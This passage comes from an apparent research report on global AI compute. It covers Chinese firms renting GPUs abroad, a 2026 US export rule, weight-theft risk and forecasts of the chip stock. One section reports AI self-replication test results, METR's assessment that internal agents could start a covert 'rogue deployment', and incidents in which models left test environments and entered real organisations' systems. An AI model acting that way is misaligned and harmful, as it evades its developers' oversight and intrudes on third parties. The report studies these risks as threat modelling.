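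ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use these machines for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and the datacentres. One reader objected that this delay shouldn't matter, which seems right, because the chips in a training cluster have to exchange data quickly with each other, not with the engineers who started the run. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

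Tan also describes individual leases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian datacentre. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. Tencent has a larger deal with Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* in Tom's Hardware. If those are all Blackwells, they would add about 250,000 H100e.

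Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs in Europe to serve its models. One proposal would have required it to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. According to Tom's Hardware, neoclouds and their financiers added this premium to allow for a possible ban.

### The export rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, restricted these rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to keep companies from using datacentres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales.

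According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule's main provision requires a supplier to have a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a datacentre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

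A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. For an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, also puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Renting that many would cost about $30 million a year at Nebius's October list price. INF Tech's cluster was more than seven times the threshold, and Tencent's Japanese lease was about 50 times. Dividing a lease among several sites doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, because BIS adds together the compute in datacentres that share work.

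The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A foreign datacentre needs authorisation to start using installed chips for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The main exception is for computing power that runs only recommender systems, if the supplier reports the arrangement. This would let ByteDance keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok users.

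Renting inside the United States may still be possible. Tan pointed out in May that a chip sold to an American company for domestic use isn't an export, which left BIS with few tools to control who used it remotely. The new rule also relies on controlling exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't clearly close that gap. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies are exploring access to American and European datacentres through local firms without obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the newspaper that these arrangements would be risky and that clusters large enough for training would be hard to find.

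The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote use. Congress hasn't passed that bill, so BIS is now claiming at least some of the authority it had asked Congress to provide.

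BIS also says that much of this renting was already illegal. A rule from October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now interprets this to include chips that such a company only uses remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about the claim, since companies had signed leases believing the renting was legal. WilmerHale describes the older restriction more narrowly, as applying when a Chinese company buys the chips or uses more than half of a datacentre's compute.

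The first reactions suggest the rule will have a large effect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay his company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Bankers were reconsidering a plan to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that supplies ByteDance. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese AI developers. However, the deadline for existing hosts has not yet passed, and BIS may grant some licences.

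American developers might gain capacity as a result. If Chinese companies had to give up a million H100e, a developer that already had 2 million and rented all of them would have a headroom of 1.5. Some owners would need new tenants, and one Singapore-based group had already complained that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters if the supplier reports the shipments. The restriction would still cover freed machines used to train or supply models for Chinese companies, even if the direct tenant is from somewhere else, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

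### Customer checks, pending bills and Nvidia's own limits

The November rule makes chip suppliers ask foreign datacentres who their customers are and who owns those customers. Suppliers must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. These checks are much narrower than the general duty to verify customers' identities that the Biden administration proposed for American cloud providers in January 2024. In 2026, ChinaTalk was still calling for the government to implement that proposal.

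Other measures have less force or less certain status, although news reports often discuss them alongside the rule.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November export rule | Licences for large rentals by Chinese companies, with ownership checks | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Explicit power for the Commerce Department to regulate remote use of chips | Passed the House in January, but not the Senate |
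| Chip Security Act | Location tracking by chipmakers and reports of suspected diversion | Pending in Congress |
| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports by cloud providers of suspected misuse | Introduced in June |
| Nvidia's location tracking | Chips at certain cloud providers outside the United States | Announced by Nvidia |
| Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers | Share of a cloud provider's services | Known only from press reports |

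None of the three bills would limit an American AI developer's rentals. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* and Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* give the status of the first two. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, describes the third.

The Financial Times, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia now requires its cloud partners in every region to keep at least 51% of their services for non-Chinese customers. Nvidia reportedly gave the instruction verbally and applied it only to new deals. It has neither confirmed nor denied the report. CNBC's sources described a similar policy of refusing to sell chips to customers who rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Nvidia may have chosen the threshold to match the "more than half" test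 in the older export restriction.

For large datacentres, the new rule is much stricter than Nvidia's quota. A provider with 100,000 H100e could rent up to 49,000 of them to Chinese companies under the quota, but under the new rule it would need a licence for anything above about 758. The quota now matters mainly where BIS grants a licence. It also shows how a dominant supplier can limit whom its customers rent to without a new law, because a cloud provider that loses access to Nvidia's next chips has few good alternatives.

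### Model weights on other companies' machines

An American developer can legally rent from most providers, but it may not want to put its best model on all of their machines. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of the whole training run, and the developer can't recall the copy. Over a fast connection, the copying could take only minutes.

Using more hosts increases this risk. If each host has an independent probability *p* of a theft in a given year, the probability of at least one theft among *n* hosts is:

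1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a hypothetical rate of 1% per host, this comes to about 10% for ten hosts and 87% for 200. The smaller hosts might have weaker security, which would raise the 87%.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, recommends that developers keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. It also recommends hardware that protects the weights while chips are using them, which could reduce how much a developer has to trust the machine's owner. The report defines five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments.

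Published safety frameworks have allowed developers to run models on outside hosts under certain conditions. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 required the company to document how its models would meet the relevant security standard in both its own environment and a partner's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised that year, recommended security levels based on RAND's scale, with stronger protection for more dangerous capabilities. If a more capable model needs stronger security, fewer hosts will qualify to run it. The highly capable systems that are forecast to run as very large numbers of copies could therefore have the fewest acceptable hosts.

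OpenAI and Anthropic already accept much of this risk, since they rent almost all of their compute, Anthropic partly from a direct competitor. The November rule formally loosened legal restrictions on sending weights abroad by removing an export category for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created that category in January 2025, but the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

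A developer restricted to renting from large hosts would lose access to only a little over 1 million of the 9 million H100e in King's count, though probably to a larger share of the chips installed since then.

Attackers also look for access through organisations that work with developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received a warning in May 2026 that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models (METR, 2026). It had information from developers but not the model weights. METR says the hackers found no way into its non-public data, though some sensitive model outputs were exposed by mistake at the time.

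### AI systems with no accountable customer

Chinese companies' leases are a poor guide to what computing power an AI system could obtain by itself, because Tencent and ByteDance are known companies that can sign contracts, pay deposits and go to court. An AI system without an accountable customer would have none of these advantages unless it deceived someone who had them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills such a system would need to copy itself onto other machines. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows success rates in controlled tests rising from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though the institute cautioned that models might not succeed under real conditions. The institute's earlier paper, *RepliBench* (2025), found that models could often set up rented machines in tests but struggled to pass providers'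 identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these scores probably understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

A success rate on separate skills doesn't directly give the chance of a complete success. If an attempt required five independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time:

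0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

At 90% per step, the figure would be 59%. Ten independent attempts with an 8% chance each would have a better than even chance of at least one success, if nobody noticed the failures and intervened. Assuming independence probably overstates the chance, because a provider that detects one attempt can block similar ones.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined more recent systems, the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. Such a deployment would most naturally use the developer's own clusters, so it would take compute away from the developer's other work without adding any outside capacity.

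AI systems have also gained access to outside computers without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. These incidents are strong evidence that a model can cross a boundary its developer meant to enforce. But access to an ordinary computer is not enough to run a frontier model, since a model with a trillion weights needs at least a server full of datacentre chips.

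None of these tests or incidents shows an AI system controlling a large amount of computing power on its own. The tests measured skills, and the incidents involved access to computers rather than sustained control of many AI chips.

### The size of one theft by people

A case from March 2026 gives a rough sense of scale, although it involved people rather than an AI system. They stole a credential for METR's account and used it to access publicly available AI models for about three weeks. METR valued the usage at approximately $600,000. This was the commercial value of the credits rather than a cash loss, because the developer had given them to METR for free (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*).

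If the thieves had spent the same amount on H100s at $4.50 an hour, they could have rented about 265 of them for the three weeks:

600,000 ÷ (21 × 24 × 4.50) ≈ 265

This probably overestimates the compute they used. The price of using a model through an API (the connection through which software sends it requests) covers the developer's research, staff and profit as well as its chips. But large developers pay less than $4.50 per chip-hour, which on its own would make the estimate too low. For example, if 40% of the price went on chips that cost $2.35 an hour, the stolen usage would be equivalent to about 200 H100s.

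Even 265 H100s would be only 0.02% of the computing power Anthropic was using in December 2025. But at the rate calculated earlier for large batches, they could run about 3,300 slow copies of Mistral Large 4, so a small theft of computing power can support a lot of activity. However, the thieves could only send requests to models on the developer's machines, not load a different one, and they lost access when METR cancelled the credential.

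The theft lasted so long partly because METR was an unusual customer. Its evaluations normally used very large numbers of tokens, its free credits had no natural spending ceiling, and it couldn't set a limit on that credential. A company that paid for its usage would probably have noticed a $600,000 bill sooner. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and started monitoring for unusual use.

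Obtaining a much larger amount this way would be harder to hide. Matching a tenth of Anthropic's December 2025 fleet would take about 450 simultaneous thefts of this size. Renting the same capacity at $4.50 per H100e-hour would cost nearly $13 million a day, and an AI system trying to rent it would compete for chips with companies that had signed contracts and paid in advance.

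## Forecasts of the compute available to future systems

Nearly all forecasts assume that a developer gets its compute openly, by building datacentres or signing leases. They differ in how many of the world's chips one AI system could use. Some count only the machines that trained it, and others count every AI chip in existence.

### Four treatments of outside capacity

Forecasts based on the training run ignore capacity outside the developer's own clusters. They also leave out much of the capacity inside them. *Counting AGIs* projects about 170,000 H100e for 2026, a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's fleet was about a ninth of the world's operational stock, so the gap between the projection and OpenAI's fleet is proportionally about as large as the gap between that fleet and the world's stock.

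A second approach multiplies the world stock by the share that a leading company would control. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, used it for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to produce 1.65 times as much chip area:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2

Growth at about this rate would take the stock from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Dean expected production to be limited by the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Capacity for both would double each year, but newer designs are harder to make, so the forecast uses 1.65. The supply of silicon wafers was a more distant limit, since in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the most suitable production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that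 makes most AI chips.

On the demand side, Dean used OpenAI as the example of a leading developer and forecast that its share of the world's compute would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. The combined share of the five largest American developers would rise from about 21% to about 65%, because their revenue would let them outspend everyone else. The share of other users outside China would fall from 41% to 22%. In this forecast, the leaders absorb outside capacity gradually, with no sudden expansion when a better system appears.

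Dean forecasts that in the last quarter of 2027, the leading developer will use 6% of its compute to run automated AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, since extra researchers would achieve little without compute to test their ideas. The 6% would run an average of 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second. The developer could run up to 17 times as many copies without renting more chips if it moved machines over from other work.

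Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published at Open Philanthropy in 2023, covers the whole economy. It projects global spending on compute and divides the result between training AI and running it, both in research and in ordinary production. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. The model doesn't assign chips to individual owners, so it doesn't include leases or rival bidders.

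With the default settings of Davidson's model, training the first AGI takes about 10 trillion times as much compute as running one copy for a working year of 2,000 hours. At that ratio, a small part of the training compute would run more copies than there are people, so it would hardly matter who owns the chips. In Davidson's separate GPT-4 example, the ratio is only about 400,000. The supply of chips matters much more if future systems are closer to that example.

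Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, also starts from all the world's AI chips. He estimates how many AI systems might have traits, such as stable goals and a personality, that make them candidates for moral consideration. One method projects total chip capacity and assigns a percentage of it to such systems, and the other estimates demand for each use. Together they suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, though his 95% range would cover several orders of magnitude. He expects public interest in such systems to limit their number more than compute does. Counting every chip makes sense for his question because it doesn't matter who controls the systems, but it would greatly overestimate the compute available for a single developer's projects.

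### AI 2027's stock forecast against the outcome

Dean called the production and distribution parts of the forecast "uncertain but informed" and called the part on how a company would use its compute a best guess. The production and distribution parts have held up well. The table compares them with Epoch AI's figures and with extrapolations from those figures.

| Quantity | Forecast in April 2025 | Outcome or newest estimate |
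|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold |
| World stock, mid-2026 | 27 million (interpolated) | About 31 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 49 million sold (extrapolated) |
| Leading company, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Power per H100e, 2025 | 750 watts | About 1,090 watts (OpenAI) |
| World spending on AI datacentres, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |

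Designers had sold about 12 million H100e by the middle of 2025. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch's research, gives 2.6-fold growth over the following year, which implies about 31 million by mid-2026. Extrapolating from quarterly sales gives the same number, which makes the figure of 49 million for the end of the year more credible.

Dean underestimated how much money and electricity developers would use for each H100e, though the forecast and actual spending figures may not cover exactly the same things. The stock still grew slightly faster than forecast because investors and cloud companies were willing to pay.

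The outcome for December 2027 depends on how fast the stock grows from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

| Growth per year | Stock at the end of 2027 (H100e) | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 million | Low end of what Epoch AI expected from spending plans in May 2026 |
| 2.24 | 100 million | Rate needed to match AI 2027 |
| 2.5 | 125 million | Growth in quarterly sales since 2024 |
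| 3 | 180 million | Growth of the stock in 2025 |
| 3.3 | 218 million | Trend since 2022 |

News reports most often quote the highest rate, a doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives it a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the researchers fitted a trend to the compute sold each quarter. The data include 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI has since separated 2023 from later years and found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

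The slower rate is a better guide to 2027. The stock would have to grow 3.2-fold a year to get from 31 million in mid-2026 to 180 million by the end of 2027, and 3.7-fold a year to reach 218 million. Either would be a sharp acceleration. If quarterly sales keep growing at their rate since 2024, designers will have sold 100 million H100e by about October 2027, two months ahead of the forecast. If installation takes a quarter, almost exactly 100 million would be running in December.

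Press reports sometimes confuse chips with H100e, which makes forecasts hard to compare. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, project about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, up from 20 million now, assuming the number doubles every nine months. But Epoch's nine-month figure is for the computing power of new chips, and the number of chips should rise more slowly because each generation is faster. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports Stanford University's estimate of world capacity as 17.1 million GPUs at one point and as the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s at another. The second is right, and it is close to Dean's forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025.

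### Calculating headroom

If a developer uses *C* of a running world stock *W* and obtains a fraction *f* of the rest, then:

headroom = 1 + *f* × (*W* − *C*) ÷ *C*

When *f* is 1, this reduces to *W* ÷ *C*. A developer with a share *s* of the stock can therefore grow at most 1 ÷ *s* times without new chips. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, with 1.74 million of 16 million H100e:

16 ÷ 1.74 ≈ 9.2

Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's fleet, 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, puts this ceiling between 7 and 13. If chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the central figure drops to 7. Smaller developers have higher ceilings, about 13 for Anthropic and 26 for SpaceXAI, but they would need more money relative to their size to reach them.

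Nobody could obtain every chip, so the rentable part is a more useful limit. King's count of 9 million H100e gives:

(1.74 + 9) ÷ 1.74 ≈ 6.2

That result is too high, because only about 5.5 million H100e were both running and available to rent in December 2025, the date of the figure for OpenAI. Using that number lowers the headroom to 4.2, and even that would require every other tenant to give up its machines.

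The number of copies might rise by less than the number of H100e. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak compute in mid-2026 but provided 73% of its estimated capacity to run agents. Per H100e, a Blackwell could therefore run about 2.7 times as many agents as the average of all other chips:

(0.73 ÷ 0.50) ÷ (0.27 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 2.7

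If a developer with 2 million H100e of Blackwells rents another million H100e of older chips, its headroom is 1.5 measured in H100e but only about 1.2 measured in the number of agents it can run. The difference matters because leading developers tend to get the newest chips first, and much of the remaining compute is in older chips.

The capacity figures come from a calculation for agents that each keep 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and process about 1,000 new tokens per request. When Epoch checked the method on Kimi K3, the newest Blackwell chips achieved about half of the calculated output. If other chips fall short by a similar proportion, the comparison between generations still holds.

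### How growth uses up the headroom

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's stock, so each year less of it lies outside their fleets. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the stock triples. Their compute grows a third faster than the world's, so after *t* years their share is:

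0.20 × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The developers' combined share of total computing power doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Over that period, the most computing power they could jointly use falls from 5 times what they already have to 2.4 times, and then to about 1.2 times. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

The starting point is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the operational stock at the end of 2025. But the stock is no longer tripling each year. If the two developers still quadruple their compute each year while the stock grows 2.5-fold, their share reaches 80% in about three years and 100% about six months later.

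Figures for 2026 suggest that the squeeze has begun. Outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic imply about four times as much compute as a year earlier. Together, the two would have nearly 12 million H100e, or 30% of the roughly 39 million that should be running at the end of 2026. OpenAI's ceiling would fall from 9.2 to about 5.6 in a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

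In AI 2027's compute forecast, too, the leader has the least room to expand when the most capable system appears. With 20% of the chip stock in December 2027, it could grow at most fivefold on existing chips, compared with twentyfold when it had 5%.

Other companies may also become less willing to let others use their chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that demand for AI-generated tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Companies that rent chips have little reason to sublet them while their own customers are waiting for capacity.

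Epoch AI calculates that once the headroom is gone, continuing to quadruple compute each year would require capital spending on AI to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Spending on that scale would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise compute would grow more slowly, though even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

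### Headroom expressed as time

Because the stock is growing so quickly, obtaining outside capacity is equivalent to having a later year's compute early. If the stock doubles every *d* months:

months gained = *d* × log₂(headroom)

With the older doubling time of seven months, a headroom of 6 equals about 18 months of growth. With a doubling time of nine months, it equals about 23 months, and the ninefold ceiling equals about 28. A headroom of 1.5, which a developer might realistically achieve, equals 4 or 5 months, depending on the doubling time.

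Ignoring outside capacity causes a limited error in forecast dates, because a developer with a constant share of the chip stock would reach the same amount of compute within about two years as new chips are added. The error matters more for forecasts of the first months after a new system appears, since a head start of even a few months could be decisive in a race between developers.

Outside capacity is equivalent to even fewer months of growth when measured in agents rather than H100e. Epoch measured 4.6-fold annual growth in agent capacity (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), and at that rate a headroom of 6 equals 14 months of growth. Epoch expects growth to slow because the step from Hopper to Blackwell was unusually large. It calculates that a GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as an H200, but that Rubin can serve only about 2.2 times as many as a GB300.

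### The larger uncertainty about compute per copy

Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million "digital workers" with GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. The 90% range was 400,000 to about 300 million. A digital worker means enough output to match one person's working day on tasks the model can do.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day. It assumed that the company had about 1.1 million H100e at the time and used 44% of it, or 480,000 H100e, for inference. At 5% to 30% of peak speed, those chips could perform around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which suggests 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other software that uses the model, which gave 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining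 the two methods gave about 19 trillion.

The next step is to decide how many tokens equal a day's work, and this is where the estimates diverge. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

In METR's tests, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run between 2.4 and 24 million AI workers. Epoch blended this approach with one based on how much a person thinks, because neither is clearly right. For a task such as translation, the model needs far fewer tokens than the approach based on human thinking would suggest.

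A third method divides the same 10²⁵ operations a day by the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Carlsmith thought might match a human brain. That gives only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch describes this as roughly 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the two figures it prints differ by a factor of 70.)

The table converts these and other estimates into the number of copies that one H100e could run. The estimates define a copy differently, since a digital worker does eight hours' work a day and the copies in the other rows run around the clock.

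| Estimate | Copies per H100e |
|---|---|
| Brain comparison, OpenAI in 2025 | 0.2 |
| Agents on chips shipped through 2027, Epoch AI | 0.3–1.4 |
| AI 2027, last quarter of 2027, at 430 tokens a second | 0.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 with 200 conversations on 16 H100s | 12.5 |
| Digital workers, central estimate | 15 |
| Digital workers, 90% range | 0.8–625 |

The second row comes from an October 2026 report by Epoch AI, which estimates that chips shipped through 2027 will have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models. Dividing these figures by about 120 million H100e gives the range in the table. The result is low mainly because agents keep long records of their work in memory. With efficient open models, the same chips could run billions of agents.

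The number of copies also depends heavily on how fast each one runs. Dean estimated that 1,000 powerful inference chips, of a kind that a developer might design for itself in 2027, could run 440,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion weights at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. A developer could also choose a speed in between, depending on how easily its work divides into parallel tasks.

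The 90% range for the number of digital workers spans a factor of 750, which is much larger than any plausible headroom. The most OpenAI could have gained from other people's chips was a factor of about nine. If the number of workers per H100e stayed the same, OpenAI's larger fleet of December 2025 could have run about 11 million digital workers, and all the operational AI chips in the world could have run about 100 million. But uncertainty about how much a token is worth puts the number for OpenAI's own fleet anywhere between about 600,000 and 475 million.

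Headroom still matters, because better tests of what a system can do with a given number of tokens could quickly narrow the estimate of compute per copy. Once a developer knows that number, the chips it can get determine how many copies it runs.

### Low, middle and high cases for a future system

The cases below are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts. They assume that a developer releases a much more capable system in December 2027, when the developer is using 15 million of the 100 million H100e then running. That fleet is at the low end of AI 2027's projection for the leading developer and close to what OpenAI would have if its growth continued. The shares are judgements based on past deals and growth rates.

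| Period and case | World stock (H100e) | Developer's share | Developer's compute (H100e) | Multiple of starting compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks, low | 100 million | 15% | 15 million | 1 |
| First weeks, middle | 100 million | 17.5% | 17.5 million | 1.2 |
| First weeks, high | 100 million | 25% | 25 million | 1.7 |
| After one year, low | 200 million | 15% | 30 million | 2 |
| After one year, middle | 250 million | 24% | 60 million | 4 |
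| After one year, high | 300 million | 40% | 120 million | 8 |
| After two years, low | 300 million | 15% | 45 million | 3 |
| After two years, middle | 500 million | 35% | 175 million | 12 |
| After two years, high | 750 million | 60% | 450 million | 30 |

In the first weeks, the low case applies if the developer refuses to put the model on unfamiliar hosts, or if nobody will give up machines. The middle case adds 2.5% of the world's stock of compute, about the same share as Anthropic's June 2026 deal with SpaceX. The high case needs four such deals at once, which would cost about $290 billion a year at the June price. Prices per H100e may be lower by then because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but such a large, sudden purchase would push prices up.

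The developer could gain more in those weeks by reassigning its own machines. For example, raising the share of its fleet that runs copies for its own projects from 10% to 50% would give it five times as many copies. It could do this without negotiating with anyone, though it would have to postpone training and experiments or serve fewer customers.

After a year, most of the growth comes from new chips in every case, since few existing leases end in that time. In the low case, the developer keeps its share of a stock that doubles, so its compute doubles too. In the middle case, its compute quadruples, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. This requires 30% of all the chips installed during the forecast year. The developer would have ordered many of them before the system existed, so only part of this growth is a response to the new system. The high case requires more than half of all new chips,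 which is possible only if the system earns enough for the developer to outbid nearly everyone, and if chip designers and cloud companies are willing to depend so heavily on one customer.

None of the cases includes copies that partner clouds run for their own customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models might add about a quarter to OpenAI's compute, though it later considered that figure high. A similar increase here would add nearly 4 million H100e in the first weeks, more than the middle case gains from renting, but none of it would go to the developer's own projects.

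If each copy needs one H100e, the developer could run as many copies as it has H100e in the table, which is 15 to 25 million in the first weeks and 45 to 450 million after two years. Using Epoch's estimate for agents that use frontier models would widen the range for the first weeks to about 4 to 35 million, mostly because it is uncertain how much compute each agent needs.

The high case for the second year is the least likely. Even at the 550 watts per H100e that Dean projected for 2027, a stock of 750 million H100e would need over 400 gigawatts, about 30% of US generating capacity. In 2025, OpenAI's chips drew nearly 50% more power than Dean had forecast for that year. Unless later chips are far more efficient, this growth would require building power stations much faster than any country except China has recently managed.
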